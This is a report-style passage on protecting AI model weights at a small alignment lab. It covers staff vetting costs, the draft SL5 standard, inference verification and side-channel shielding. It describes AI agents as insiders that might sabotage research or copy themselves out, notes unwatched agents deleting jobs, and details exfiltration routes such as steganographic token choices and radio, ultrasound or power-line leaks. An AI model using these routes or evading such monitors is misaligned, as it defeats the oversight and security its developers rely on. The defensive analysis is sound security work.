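The Ding case gives a lab little reason to exclude foreigners as a group. Ding is a Chinese national, but Google should have been worried by his second job, his own company and the thousands of pages in his personal account. Rules about conduct would have caught all three, and would apply equally to an American. A lab can ask everyone about foreign contacts and outside work without treating nationality as evidence of guilt.

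Compartments are harder to reconcile with an open research culture. Alignment researchers often learn from colleagues' half-finished work, and many took lower pay partly for the freedom to publish. A nonprofit is freer than a company to give its ideas away. If it wants to protect only the weights, it can restrict access to the machines that hold them and leave its seminars, papers and general methods open. It can't be as open about anything a lender has asked it to keep secret, such as the details of a borrowed model's design. Researchers would also have to wait for approval before taking results out of the secure room.

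Open institutions do operate under rules like these. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Security Clearances* (2025) describes a US government laboratory that welcomes visitors and employees from around the world while following federal personnel-security rules. Some smaller bodies publish clear tests for the few people in sensitive jobs. IANA's *KSK Personnel Security Policy* covers people who handle the key that secures the top of the internet's address system, and screens them for past crimes such as computer offences, fraud and false statements to the police. Staff can accept a written list like this more easily than a manager's general impression, although it catches only people with a record.

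The SL5 Task Force has not settled how much staff monitoring is feasible in states with strict privacy laws, such as California and Illinois. A lab in San Francisco should take legal advice before it copies a defence contractor's monitoring programme.

### What vetting and monitoring would cost

The estimates below use assumed hours and prices, not suppliers' quotations. An employee who costs $500,000 a year and works 2,000 hours costs $250 an hour. The table assumes that 50 of the reference lab's 200 staff need SenL-5 and that the rest need SenL-1 to SenL-3. Fifty is also the number of people RAND would allow into an isolated room at SL3.

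| Item | Assumption | Cost per year (derived) |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting 150 staff at the lower levels | 8 hours each, every 18 months | $200,000 |
| Vetting 50 staff at SenL-5 | 40 hours each, every 13 months | $460,000 |
| Insider-risk team | 3 people | $1.5 million |
| Monitoring software | $1,000 for each of 200 staff | $200,000 |
| New staff waiting for SenL-5 access | 5 people, two months each | $420,000 |
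| Paid restrictions on SenL-5 leavers | 5 people, six months' pay each | $1.25 million |

Both kinds of vetting together cost about $660,000, or less than 1 per cent of the lab's $100 million staff bill. If interviews took twice as long as assumed, the total would rise to about $1.1 million. Rescreening the 50 every six months, as RAND recommends, would cost $1 million a year instead of $460,000. The extra cost seems reasonable given what the longer interval would have missed in Ding's case.

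The insider-risk team is the largest item, but it could be part of RAND's minimum of two dozen security staff. If the software wrongly flagged one employee in 200 each working day, the team would have about 250 false alarms to investigate every year. Assuming each takes four hours, this is half of one person's job. If the team handles these cases clumsily, colleagues will notice, and resentment of the monitoring will make the insider problem worse.

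A researcher who sits idle for two months while waiting to be vetted costs about $83,000 in pay, eight times as much as the 40 hours of checks. Provisional access, which the draft allows during vetting if the lab adds other safeguards, would reduce this cost at some risk. A full-time escort for one uncleared researcher would cost even more, at $500,000 a year, so a lab should clear people wherever it can and keep escorts for repairs and short visits.

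The figure for leavers is the least certain in the table. The draft calls for post-employment restrictions at SenL-5, and a lab might need to pay people to accept them, perhaps six months' pay. A lab that relied on confidentiality agreements alone would spend much less but have little say over where its weight custodians worked next.

### AI agents as insiders

An AI system that writes code and runs experiments inside a lab also has legitimate access. Thiergart and colleagues count a misaligned or compromised model as a distinct kind of insider, because it might sabotage research or try to copy itself out of the lab. Their first draft contains no controls specific to AI insiders, although they expect defences against foreign states to help with most of the problem. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025) argues that personnel security, the discipline of managing risks from trusted staff, has had almost no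 contact with AI security, and that risks from AI insiders are even harder to see than those from people.

Some safeguards against human insiders also apply easily to AI agents. A lab can give each agent only the access its task requires and demand a human's approval for operations on weights. Interviews and references are not much use for a model, so the lab has to rely more on monitoring. Unwatched agents at Anthropic deleted jobs, which is a small example of what happens without monitoring.

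Monitoring AI agents takes computing power because other models have to read what the agents do. OpenAI reportedly estimated in August 2026 that its new monitoring would need about 20 per cent as much computing as the work being monitored. The calculations below assume that the same share applies, that agents use a quarter of each site's computing, and that chips last five years.

| | Small site | Large site | Status |
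|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware cost per year | $6.4 million | $800 million | Derived |
| Share of the site used for monitoring | 5 per cent | 5 per cent | Derived |
| Monitoring cost per year, without electricity | $320,000 | $40 million | Derived |

Monitoring agents costs less than one employee at the small site. At the large site it costs more than three times the $12 million for RAND's minimum security team, and the cost would grow as agents took over more of the work. If agents used three-quarters of the large site's computing, monitoring them would cost $120 million a year, more than the total pay of the human staff.

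## The draft standard for defence against the strongest states

Vetting, monitoring and two-person rules make theft harder, but a lab that expects the strongest states to try needs a design that still protects the weights after some of these measures fail. Version 0.1 of the SL5 Standard, which Thiergart and colleagues released in March 2026, details such a design. It is an overlay, a set of additions to NIST's catalogue of security controls. It covers only the measures that a lab has to plan years ahead and contains no prices.

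### The attacker and the target

The standard assumes RAND's strongest class of attacker, OC5, with about 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. These attackers have techniques years ahead of anything public and can use access their state has built up over decades. Their maximum budget is about 31 times the price of the hardware at the reference lab's small site (derived). A state is unlikely to spend that much to steal a nonprofit's own work, but a borrowed copy of a model's weights is as useful to a thief as the original, and the thief can target the holder with the weakest defences.

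Thiergart and colleagues mainly had in mind a company close to automating AI research, whose best model would be worth more inside the lab than on sale to customers. They therefore want to protect other assets besides the weights, including research ideas and software, the data that goes into a model, and the answers that come out. An attacker could use the data to plant hidden behaviour, and a rival could use the answers for distillation. They also want to prevent sabotage.

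### A weight file's route through the lab

If the reference lab borrows a one-terabyte model from a lender that follows the same standard, the file arrives on encrypted drives, because the lender's system can't send a file that large over a network.

The drives go to a weight enclave, which is the inner of two networks. The outer one, the SL5 Network, is air-gapped from the outside world. It can join several buildings, including a city office far from the chips. Traffic between buildings passes through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so a flaw in one device doesn't expose the traffic. The enclave holds only the machines that need the weights for training, running, fine-tuning or interpreting the model. Each enclave must fit inside one building, and no network link may join two enclaves directly.

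Results leave the enclave over a link whose hardware limits its speed, so the cap should hold even if an intruder gets past every other defence unnoticed. Thiergart and colleagues let each lab set its own cap. The reference lab would have to limit the link to about 317 bytes a second for a useful 100-gigabyte copy of the weights to take ten years to steal. At an assumed four bytes a token, that still allows 6.8 million tokens a day, or about 137,000 for each of 50 researchers, which is more than anyone could read (all derived). The cap works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that people need. Labs can save capacity by summarising results inside the enclave, or by removing the model's intermediate reasoning before its answers leave. Anything too large for the link has to travel on encrypted drives under physical protection.

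The draft bases its building requirements on ICD 705, the US intelligence agencies' rules for SCIFs. Walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, normally without windows. People enter through pairs of interlocking doors, and they can't bring in wireless devices, cameras or microphones. Shielding and power filters stop radio signals and changes in power use from leaking information. Guards have to answer an alarm within five minutes if sensitive material is out in the open, or fifteen if it is in an approved safe. Running servers can't be kept in a safe, so the five-minute limit probably applies, and the guards would have to be on the site or very close to it. Cables that carry enclave traffic out of the secure area need hardened, alarmed conduit even when the traffic is encrypted, whereas an ordinary SCIF needs this only for unencrypted traffic.

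Each rack that handles protected weights also has its own shielded enclosure. It must weaken radio signals between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power (derived). The enclosure protects the weights if the room's shielding has a flaw. Thiergart and colleagues also worry that an advanced model could send secret messages by varying the radio emissions of its own hardware. They haven't settled whether a weaker shield would be enough.

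The lab must test and cryptographically sign all code before it runs in the enclave, including kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on AI chips. Signing each kernel separately is not enough, because an intruder who controls the host computer could run approved, individually harmless operations in an order that copies the weights out bit by bit. The draft suggests either having the chip accept operations only in an approved sequence, or having the lab join many operations into a few large kernels and check that no combination of them leaks data.

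The chips also have to protect the weights from the host computer they are plugged into. Data reaches the chip encrypted. The chip then shuts the host out of its memory, decrypts the data, does the calculation and encrypts the result before letting the host back in. Chips encrypt what they send each other, and they prove their identity and which software they are running before receiving anything sensitive. Because the weights have to be decrypted inside a chip while it works, the chip needs protection against someone opening it up.

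Controlling what comes in is harder, because researchers need outside text, code and test questions, any of which could contain hidden instructions or training examples meant to corrupt a model. All of it goes first to a physically separate staging area, where software screens it and people review what the software flags. But Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best screening available can't stop a sophisticated attacker. The design therefore protects a model better against theft than against sabotage.

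### What money can buy now

Thiergart and colleagues don't rate each requirement by availability, so the ratings in the table are judgements based on their descriptions. The entries on chips are current as of March 2026.

| Requirement | Status | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Air-gapped network | On sale | Changing how staff work |
| Paired encryption devices | On sale | Only government bodies and their contractors can get the strongest kind |
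| Hardware cap on outgoing data | Parts on sale | Choosing the limit, then building and testing the link |
| Signed code only | Tools on sale | Reviewing all the code |
| SCIF-type rooms | Years of lead time | Has to be part of the building's design |
| Shielded racks | Long lead time | Getting power and cooling through the shield; unsettled specification |
| Chips that shut out their host | Partly exist | Has to be part of the chip's design |
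| AI chips that resist physical attack | Not available to the full standard | Commercial designs don't try to stop physical attacks |
| Defence against combined operations | Research only | Unproven for training and interpretability |
| Reliable screening of incoming data | Does not exist | Unsolved research problem |

Nvidia's Blackwell chips can isolate their memory and check the code they run, but both features depend on a protected area in the host's main processor, so the chips can't defend themselves independently. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, doesn't require the lab to trust the host's processor, but it isn't for sale.

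No lab could have fully complied in March 2026, whatever its budget. It could still have got much of the protection, because the air gap, the cap and the guarded room don't depend on the missing chip features. It would be weakest against an attacker who tampered with the chips before delivery. Labs can test a sample on arrival, but Thiergart and colleagues warn that a backdoor added during manufacture could get round every other defence in the chip.

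### Switching within six months

The Task Force wants labs to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to move to SL5 within six months of deciding to. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, an overview from the Institute for Security and Technology, the think tank that hosted the project, gives a range of three to six months.

Six months might be enough to move the weights into a finished enclave, cut the outside connections and train the staff, but it is too short to build a SCIF-type facility and much too short to redesign a chip. A lab that wants the option therefore has to choose a site, design the building and start vetting staff now. It also has to try out its research tools under an air gap while it can still reverse the change. Chip makers need the security requirements while they are planning a new chip, because they can't add these features once the design has gone to the factory.

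Buying chips too early could be expensive. If better-protected chips came out two years after the reference lab equipped its site, replacing the old ones would mean writing off three-fifths of their cost, assuming a five-year life and no resale. This would be about $19 million at the small site and $2.4 billion at the large one (derived). The small site could buy ordinary chips and accept the risk, while the large one would do better to wait or get a firm promise from the supplier. Neither site has much influence over chip design. The small one would buy only 576 chips, so it would have to rely on features that big companies had requested.

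Stopping work during the switch would cost the lab up to $50 million in pay, plus $400 million in depreciation on chips at the large site (both derived). An existing lab would presumably keep working on less sensitive models instead. A new nonprofit could avoid the switch by finishing its secure site before it borrowed any weights.

The timetable may also be too slow for the danger it is meant to address. If Anthropic's date is right, automated research will arrive in early 2027, well before 2028. The Institute for Security and Technology expects that, on the current path, AI will probably reach the threshold of automated research before any lab reaches SL5. In *Security*, a talk from May 2025, Thiergart said the effort was probably about three years late. MATS, a research training programme that recruits people to help, says in *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)* that the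 team is now working with frontier labs on a prototype data centre.

### Other American work on standards

The US government has no finished standard that a lab could use instead. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft that NIST published for comment in July, concludes that AI data centres lack established security standards, guidelines and best practices. The draft covers only the computing environment and leaves buildings, power and cooling, staff and the supply chain to separate work, so it omits many of the most expensive parts of the SL5 design.

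The two drafts also assume different kinds of data centre. Guo and Tomlinson start from scientific supercomputers and describe a site that serves outside users and often shares its machines among several tenants. They recommend logging queries and answers, checking every user and device continuously, using confidential computing and requiring a person's approval for critical actions. They list air gaps and rate limits only as options for some sites. The SL5 design requires both the air gap and the cap, and no part of its protected network faces the public.

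The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a gap analysis from February, is closer to the nonprofit's situation because it looks at data centres with a single owner and user. It finds that the most widely used security standards, including NIST's catalogue, remain useful but were not written for AI training. It recommends writing overlays on that catalogue, the method Thiergart and colleagues used in their draft a month later.

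The gap analysis identifies two problems that version 0.1 doesn't address with specific controls. One is checkpoints, the copies of a half-trained model that a lab saves so that it can restart after a fault. Each copy is portable, and a large site makes many of them because its hardware fails often. Guo and Tomlinson report daily and sometimes hourly failures at the largest sites. The enclave rules would cover checkpoints of a protected model, but the lab would have to track every copy and every failed disk.

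The other problem is the management network. Servers contain a small separate processor that lets administrators restart them and change their software remotely. It works independently of the main operating system, so an intruder who controls it can bypass ordinary defences, and the damage can spread across the whole cluster. Version 0.1 is deliberately partial, and the full standard is meant to build on the US defence department's existing rules for classified systems. Until then, a lab that followed only the draft could end up with shielded racks but a poorly protected management network.

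These efforts may yet converge. The programme for a July workshop at NIST (2026) lists talks on the SL5 overlay, on an adaptation of ICD 705 for AI data centres called AI705, and on a RAND standard for SL3. The SL3 standard may be the most useful of the three for a small nonprofit, which could meet it without waiting for new chips.

### How much research would slow down

Some people in AI safety expect SL5 to hinder a lab's work considerably, especially if the lab adopts it in a hurry. Much safety research consists of trying things on the strongest model available, which works best when many people have broad access and get results quickly. Under SL5, researchers would wait for approvals, export less data and have fewer colleagues to discuss their results with. In *Security*, Thiergart accepted part of this argument. She said that compartments as strict as the government's would reduce AI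 companies' productivity too much, and that few engineers would agree to move to a remote data centre.

The SL5 draft may make training across several sites infeasible, because enclaves at different sites would have to exchange large updates by sending drives. Companies link data centres because a single one can run short of power, cooling or space. Microsoft joins its sites with dedicated fibre so that they can train a model together. If a training step took ten seconds (assumed), sites that exchanged updates at every step would do so 8,640 times a day (derived), while a courier might manage one exchange a day. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and error, could work with daily exchanges. They also ask whether encrypted long-distance links could ever be safe enough against a state. If so, they might relax the rule. The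 reference lab has only one site, so it would lose little except the chance to pool its chips with a partner's.

Interpretability research would suffer more, because it has to happen inside the enclave, where the draft bans interactive coding. Interpretability researchers often work in notebooks, programs in which they run a few lines of code, look at the result and change the next line. Exporting the data to work on it elsewhere would be slow. If one layer of a model produced 10,000 two-byte numbers for each token (assumed), exporting that layer's activity for a 1,000-token document would take about 17.5 hours (derived), even using the lab's entire link of 317 bytes per second.

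Code review would also take a lot of labour. If 50 researchers each made ten changes a day and a reviewer spent ten minutes on each change, the lab would need about ten full-time reviewers, costing about $5 million a year. If the researchers first tested their methods on a less sensitive model outside the enclave and each submitted one finished change a day, one reviewer would be enough, at about $500,000 a year (hours assumed, costs derived). The lab could also approve a general interpretability tool once and let researchers choose the layers and prompts. A more flexible tool would save more time but give a thief more operations to combine.

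To keep some work fast, the draft lets code that hasn't passed full human review, including experiments the protected model has written, run in confined machines on the outer network. That network can extend to a city office so that engineers needn't live near the chips, but the office would need the same secure construction.

Preparation may reduce the cost further. *Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO*, a post for labs' chief information security officers, argues that waiting until security is urgent would hurt productivity more, because engineers would have to use whatever the lab could put together quickly. It suggests trying an air-gapped network in a new office first. According to MATS, the SL5 team plans to measure researchers' productivity under an air gap and to develop cheaper designs with the labs.

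Neither side has published a measurement of the slowdown. The argument for preparing early is convincing, since a lab that starts early can fix its tools before it depends on them. But the lab would still have to review enclave code, and that review slows the kind of work an alignment lab most wants to do. If the 50 researchers with enclave access lost a third of their output, the cost would be about $8 million a year in pay. If all 200 staff did, it would be $33 million (loss assumed, costs derived). A nonprofit therefore has good reason to keep most projects outside the enclave and admit only those that need the protected weights.

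### What a lab without customers could leave out

A nonprofit's biggest saving comes from having no customers. Thiergart's 2025 talk left open whether a lab could run a model at all at SL5. The draft allows a lab to run it internally, but a company that used the design would still have to stop selling access to the protected model. A nonprofit would lose no revenue, and it could keep the cap on outgoing data very low because only its own researchers need the results.

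A lab with one building could also do without the long-distance encryption devices and the couriers. The small site's eight racks might fit in a city building with enough power, near where the researchers already live.

A lab that publishes its methods has fewer secrets to protect. Thiergart and colleagues say that the relevant parts of ICD 705 depend on whether a lab wants to prevent only the theft of weights and encryption keys, or also sabotage and the theft of research ideas. They don't list which rules a lab could drop if it were concerned only with weights and keys. Soundproofing is an obvious candidate, since it protects conversations rather than files. If the lender already sells access to the same model, the nonprofit also has less reason to guard the model's ordinary answers against distillation. It would still have reason to guard the answers of a version with the safety training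 removed, because they could be dangerous.

Borrowing a finished model also reduces the amount of incoming data, because the lab would need prompts and fine-tuning examples but not the enormous body of original training text. People could then check a larger share of the incoming data by hand.

Having no customers doesn't make the building, the shielded racks, the guards or the strictest tier of vetting any easier. The air gap also creates a problem that a company with its own models wouldn't have, because researchers on the protected network couldn't use commercial AI coding assistants over the internet. They would need the lender's permission to use the borrowed model for coding help, or the lab would have to run an open-weight model on the outer network, using some of its own chips.

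## Slowing theft with output checks and shielded racks

The hardware cap in the draft SL5 standard limits how much data can leave the weight enclave by cable. A thief could still hide stolen weights in the permitted traffic, or avoid the cable and send them by radio, sound or the power supply. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) covers weights hidden in permitted traffic. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) covers the other routes. It comes from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI.

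Both groups accept that some data will leak. They aim to slow the leak enough that the lab catches the thief, or the model goes out of date, before the thief has a useful copy.

### How long a theft takes

Greenblatt's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024) was an early argument that a cap on outgoing data might protect weights even from someone in full control of the servers. The time a theft takes is the file's size in bits (eight to a byte) divided by the leak rate in bits per second.

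MIRI considers a leak of 5 kilobits a second tolerable. The table shows how long different thefts would take at that rate.

| What the thief wants | Size | Time at 5 kilobits a second (derived) |
|---|---|---|
| Model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each | 1 terabyte | 51 years |
| Useful copy of that model, a tenth of the size | 100 gigabytes | 5 years |
| Model with 70 billion parameters, at one byte each | 70 gigabytes | 3.5 years |
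| Small add-on from fine-tuning | 100 megabytes | 44 hours |
| Encryption key | 256 bits | A twentieth of a second |

Model weights are made up of numbers called parameters. The largest models of mid-2025 had between hundreds of billions and a few trillion parameters, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025). In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026), Brown, Rivera and colleagues compressed a small model to about one bit per parameter with little loss. At that rate, a trillion-parameter model would take up 125 gigabytes, close to the size of the useful copy in the table.

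The delay needed depends on when somebody publishes an equally capable model, since a stolen copy adds little after that, and on whether anyone is looking for the theft. If the lab has a 1 per cent chance of noticing the theft each day (assumed), a thief who needs one day succeeds 99 per cent of the time, and one who needs 200 days succeeds 13 per cent of the time. If the daily chance is only 0.1 per cent, the 200-day thief succeeds 82 per cent of the time (all derived).

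Slowing a leak doesn't protect small secrets such as encryption keys. A thief who has already copied the encrypted weights, perhaps from a backup, needs only the key. The reference lab would receive its borrowed model on encrypted drives, so it should guard or destroy those drives after loading the model.

Add-ons are a harder case for an alignment lab. Researchers often fine-tune a model by training a small add-on file, called a LoRA, instead of changing all the weights. Rinberg's *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (2026) gives their typical size as 10 to 200 megabytes. If the lab trained an add-on that made an open-weight model dangerous, a thief could download the model and need only steal the add-on. Even under the reference lab's cap of 317 bytes a second, the thief could extract 100 megabytes in less than four days (derived).

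### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

A company that sells access to its model has to send out a lot of text. In his post on compression, Rinberg estimates that OpenAI produces about a terabyte of text a day and that a frontier model is also about a terabyte, so an upload limit on its own would delay a thief by about a day. The reference lab's link carries 27 megabytes a day, about 37,000 times less than OpenAI's estimated output (derived).

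Rinberg and colleagues assume the thief controls the machines that run the model and has an accomplice outside who poses as a customer. The thief can't send the raw weights, because a simple filter would detect long strings of numbers. But a model usually has several reasonable choices for its next word, and the thief can use these choices as a code. If "big" stands for 0 and "large" for 1, each choice between them carries one bit of the weights, and the answer still reads normally. Hiding a message in innocent-looking material in this way is called steganography.

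The defence relies on how a model generates text. At each step the model gives every possible token a probability, and the software uses random numbers to choose one. These numbers come from a seed, a starting value that always produces the same sequence. Anyone who has the weights, the prompt and the seed can therefore work out which token an honest server would have chosen. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) write in *DiFR*, a companion paper, that sharing the seed leaves the server with almost no freedom in choosing tokens.

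In the proposed system, a gateway records every prompt, answer and seed. A separate verification server replays a random sample of these records on a trusted copy of the model and reports any answers that differ too much. The server reads the prompt and finished answer in a single pass, which gives the probabilities for every position, instead of generating the answer again one token at a time. For short texts, this makes checking three to five times cheaper than generating.

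Even an honest server's output won't always match the replay. Chips may add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding, and when two tokens are almost tied, that tiny change can affect which one is chosen. Rinberg and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o mini the same question 1,000 times with the same seed, and the answers diverged at about 5 per cent of the points where they could have, compared with 0.2 per cent for a Llama model run on their own machines. A nonprofit that controls its own hardware and has a steady workload should therefore find tampering easier to spot than a busy company would.

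The verification server allows for these near-ties by scoring how plausible each token is, given the seed. A thief who wants to avoid detection can then hide data only where an honest server might have produced either token.

### What the tests found

Rinberg and colleagues tested two Llama models from Meta and two Qwen models from Alibaba, all open-weight and with between 3 billion and 30 billion parameters. They used 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations and answers of up to 500 tokens. They calculated the most data that any thief could hide in tokens the check would accept, rather than trying out particular attacks. For the largest model, Qwen3-30B, this came to less than 0.5 per cent of the traffic, so a theft would take more than 200 times as long. In their example, stealing a one-terabyte model takes more than 200 days instead of about one.

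That example has a units error. The paper gives the daily traffic as "1000Gb", which normally means gigabits. A thousand gigabits is 125 gigabytes, and at that rate stealing the unprotected weights would take eight days. The calculation is correct only if the traffic is 1,000 gigabytes a day.

The paper is also inconsistent about the false-positive rate, the share of honest tokens that the check wrongly flags. The abstract puts it below 10⁻², or one token in 100, while the list of contributions gives 10⁻² per cent, or one in 10,000. The charts measure false positives in per cent, so the second figure is probably right. If the reference lab sent out its full 6.8 million tokens a day, it would get 680 false flags daily at the lower rate and 68,000 at the higher one (derived).

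Nobody could investigate even 680 flags a day one by one, so a lab needs a rule for combining them. Rinberg and colleagues left the choice of rule to each user. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tried the simplest rule, which raises the alarm at the first token in the most suspicious class. On each of their four models, it raised a false alarm in at least 98 per cent of simulated runs of 250 honest answers, and it also completely missed one kind of attack.

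Their alternative test adds up the evidence after each answer. It keeps the total chance of a false alarm below 1 per cent, however long the monitoring goes on. Against a thief who didn't know the seed, it typically raised the alarm within 6 to 14 answers. A thief who knew the seed and leaked slowly enough could sometimes get through all 250 answers unnoticed. The test did worst on the two models whose honest answers varied most. A thief could leak a key this slowly, but leaking a whole model would take a very long time.

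The 1 per cent limit holds only while the model, the machines and the kind of prompts stay the same as when the lab calibrated the test, and an alignment lab changes all three often. Calibration took only 250 trusted answers per model, but the lab would have to repeat it for every fine-tuned version and give the verification server a copy of that version. Neither group tested a frontier-size model.

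The original guarantee also depends on the thief being unable to alter the logs, tamper with the verification server, choose the seeds or predict which answers the server will check. At a small lab, the same two or three administrators might look after every machine, and any of them could defeat the scheme. The lab would have to give the verification server its own administrators, who have no access to the machines that run the model.

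### What checking would cost a small lab

A lab can save money by checking a sample of answers. If 1 per cent of answers contain stolen data, 460 random checks give a 99 per cent chance of including at least one of them, according to Rinberg and colleagues. But the lab may not recognise a tampered answer when it checks one. If it needs 100 examples to be sure, it would have to check 12,460 answers for the same chance of including that many.

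The reference lab could check all its output, since 6.8 million tokens a day is only 79 a second (derived). The main expense of checking would be a machine with enough memory for a second copy of the model. MIRI says one modern rack can hold more than two copies of the largest frontier models. The lab would therefore need less than half a rack, costing under $2 million, or under $400,000 a year over five years (derived). That is up to 6 per cent of the hardware budget at the small site and 0.05 per cent at the large one. Rinberg and colleagues suggest ordinary processors could also run the checks, but more slowly.

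The small site may not need to spend this money. Under its existing cap, a thief would need ten years to get a useful copy, even by stealing every byte that leaves the enclave. Checking outputs would raise this to 2,000 years (derived), which makes no practical difference.

The lab might get more from the check by raising the cap. With a cap ten times higher, researchers could take out 68 million tokens a day, and a thief would still need about 200 years to steal the weights. If the check failed completely, the thief would need one year under that cap. Raising the cap the full 200 times would be reckless, because the thief would need only 18 days if the check failed (all figures derived).

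Compression would help without weakening the cap. Rinberg reports that language models can compress chatbot text to 9 to 18 per cent of its size without losing a word, so the same link could carry roughly five to eleven times as much text. The lab would need a small model on each side of the link, one to compress the text and one to restore it. More extreme methods, in which a small model outside sends yes-or-no questions to a strong one, use far less data but don't yet work reliably.

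Neither method helps interpretability researchers much, and the cap restricts them most. A seed doesn't fix the internal numbers they export, and the last digits can vary between runs that nobody has tampered with, so a thief could probably hide data in every number.

### Leaks that avoid the cable

Checking answers is pointless if the weights can leave some other way, and Rinberg and colleagues assume that they can't. MIRI considers this problem in the context of a hypothetical international agreement on AI, under which inspectors would monitor a data centre's cables to see what its chips are doing. The owner might try to get data past the inspectors through a side channel.

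The table gives speeds measured in experiments, taken from MIRI's survey and from a comparison in *BitJabber* (Zhan, Zhang and Koutsoukos, 2020). None of the experiments took place in an AI data centre.

| Route | Measured speed, bits a second | What the thief needs on the inside | Time to leak 100 gigabytes (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound through 6 cm of steel | 17 million | Hidden transmitter | 13 hours |
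| Ultrasound through steel and water | 4 million | Hidden transmitter | 2 days |
| Ultrasound in air | 800,000 at 0.7 m; 180,000 at 6 m | Hidden transmitter | 12 to 51 days |
| Radio signals from memory chips | 300,000 close by; 100,000 through 15 cm of concrete | Software | 31 to 93 days |
| Flashes of a hard drive's light | 4,000 | Software | 6 years |
| Changes in power use | 1,000 | Software | 25 years |
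| Magnetic fields | 40 | Software | More than 600 years |
| Heat | 0.002 | Software | More than 10 million years |

MIRI expects that a thief could send data much faster over some of these routes with purpose-built equipment. Hidden modems could send several megabits a second along a power cable, and electrical signals in the cooling water could carry hundreds of kilobits a second. Optical fibre can also pick up vibrations, which MIRI thinks could carry megabits a second.

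The radio route probably deserves the most attention, because the thief doesn't have to smuggle in a transmitter. Zhan and colleagues wrote a program that needs no special privileges on the infected computer. It reads and writes memory at varying speeds, which changes the radio signal that the memory's clock gives off. A cheap receiver in the next room can pick up the signal through a concrete wall, so locking an air-gapped computer in a concrete room is not enough. The method was 75 times faster than any earlier method they compared.

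However, the receiver must be within a few metres, and metal blocks the signal. A lab could therefore get some protection just by controlling the rooms around its racks, including those above and below.

### How noise limits a leak

MIRI bases its defences on the Shannon–Hartley theorem, which gives the fastest rate at which anyone can send data through a noisy channel:

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the maximum rate in bits a second, B is the range of frequencies available in hertz, and S/N is the signal strength divided by the noise strength. The limit applies however the sender encodes the data. A thief using a billion hertz could send no more than about 1,000 bits a second if the signal reaching the receiver were 1.4 million times weaker than the noise (a ratio of minus 62 decibels).

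A lab can lower the signal-to-noise ratio by blocking the signal or adding noise. The draft SL5 standard requires shielding around each rack that weakens radio signals by 100 decibels. Some existing metal enclosures, designed to a US National Security Agency specification, achieve this in tests. But AI racks need a lot of air, power and optical fibre, and every opening in the enclosure makes 100 decibels harder to reach. MIRI therefore suggests a cheaper, leakier enclosure with a jammer inside, which is a transmitter that fills the space with radio noise. The enclosure also keeps that noise from disturbing anyone outside.

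An antenna inside the enclosure listens for signals that shouldn't be there. To hear over its own jammer, the defender can switch the noise off briefly, at times the thief can't predict. It can also subtract the noise, since it knows exactly what it is transmitting. Researchers have done this with ordinary radios and reduced the noise by 39 decibels. A thief then has to transmit very quietly to escape notice, which, by the theorem, limits them to a very low data rate.

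### The design for eight racks

MIRI sketches a set of defences that an owner could add to an existing group of eight racks.

| Route | Defence |
|---|---|
| Radio | Sheet-metal enclosure, metal sheets between racks, jammer and listening antenna |
| Openings for air and cables | Channels with at least two right-angled bends |
| Power cables | Filters, plus noise that the defender adds and can subtract |
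| Sound through floors and frames | Air gaps between racks and vibration mounts underneath |
| Cooling water | A transparent tank in which the water falls through open air, breaking the path for sound |
| Optical fibre | Converters that turn the light into an electrical signal and back |
| Hidden devices | Visual checks, X-rays and taking some equipment apart |
| Tunnels from below | A glass plate under each rack that shatters if somebody drills into it |

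Power cables are the hardest part to shield. A filter has to let through the low-frequency mains current, and practical filters also let through frequencies up to about 10 kilohertz. MIRI calculates that each cable could therefore carry 10,000 to 67,000 bits of stolen data a second. With 64 cables serving eight racks, a thief who could use all of them would need 2 to 14 days to extract a useful copy (derived).

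Adding noise to each cable should cut its leak to tens of bits a second, but the combined leak could still exceed what the reference lab's official link can carry. If each of the 64 cables leaked 50 bits a second (assumed), the total would be 3,200 bits a second, compared with 2,536 for the official link (both derived).

A lab therefore has to set one limit on all its leaks combined. If side channels leaked a total of 5 kilobits a second, a thief using them along with the official link would need 3.4 years to get a useful copy, instead of ten (derived). Tightening the cap further would then inconvenience researchers and add very little safety. The lab would do better to measure its side channels before setting the cap.

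### The parts bill and what it leaves out

MIRI estimates that the parts would cost between $35,000 and $150,000 for eight racks. At $4 million a rack, this is between 0.1 and 0.5 per cent of the hardware's cost. The small site has eight racks, so the estimate applies to it directly.

The range is wide mainly because of the power filters. Manufacturers now make most of them by hand to order, and MIRI couldn't find out what mass production would cost. It got its lower figure by pricing the components of a filter and doubling the total to allow for assembly and testing. By contrast, the raw steel for the whole enclosure would cost less than $500.

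All the prices assume that data centres around the world are buying the same equipment. A nonprofit that ordered one set next year would have to pay for custom filters, an engineer to design the enclosure and a specialist firm to test it, so it should treat $150,000 as an optimistic estimate. MIRI calls the estimate a work in progress and leaves open whether the jamming would be legal. A lab in a city building would have to settle that question before buying anything.

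The bill leaves out the guards and inspections that the design relies on. Keeping one guard on duty at all times takes five people, who would cost $500,000 a year (derived) even at an assumed $100,000 each. That is more than three times the top of the range for parts.

Inspections could cost even more. MIRI notes that taking apart a sample of ten racks might destroy tens of millions of dollars' worth of equipment. The small site has only eight racks. Taking one apart would put $4 million of hardware at risk, and if only one rack contained a hidden device, the inspectors would have a one in eight chance of choosing it (derived). A small lab would be better off X-raying components as they arrive, before they hold weights, and comparing them with a known good example.

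### Whether the design would stop a thief

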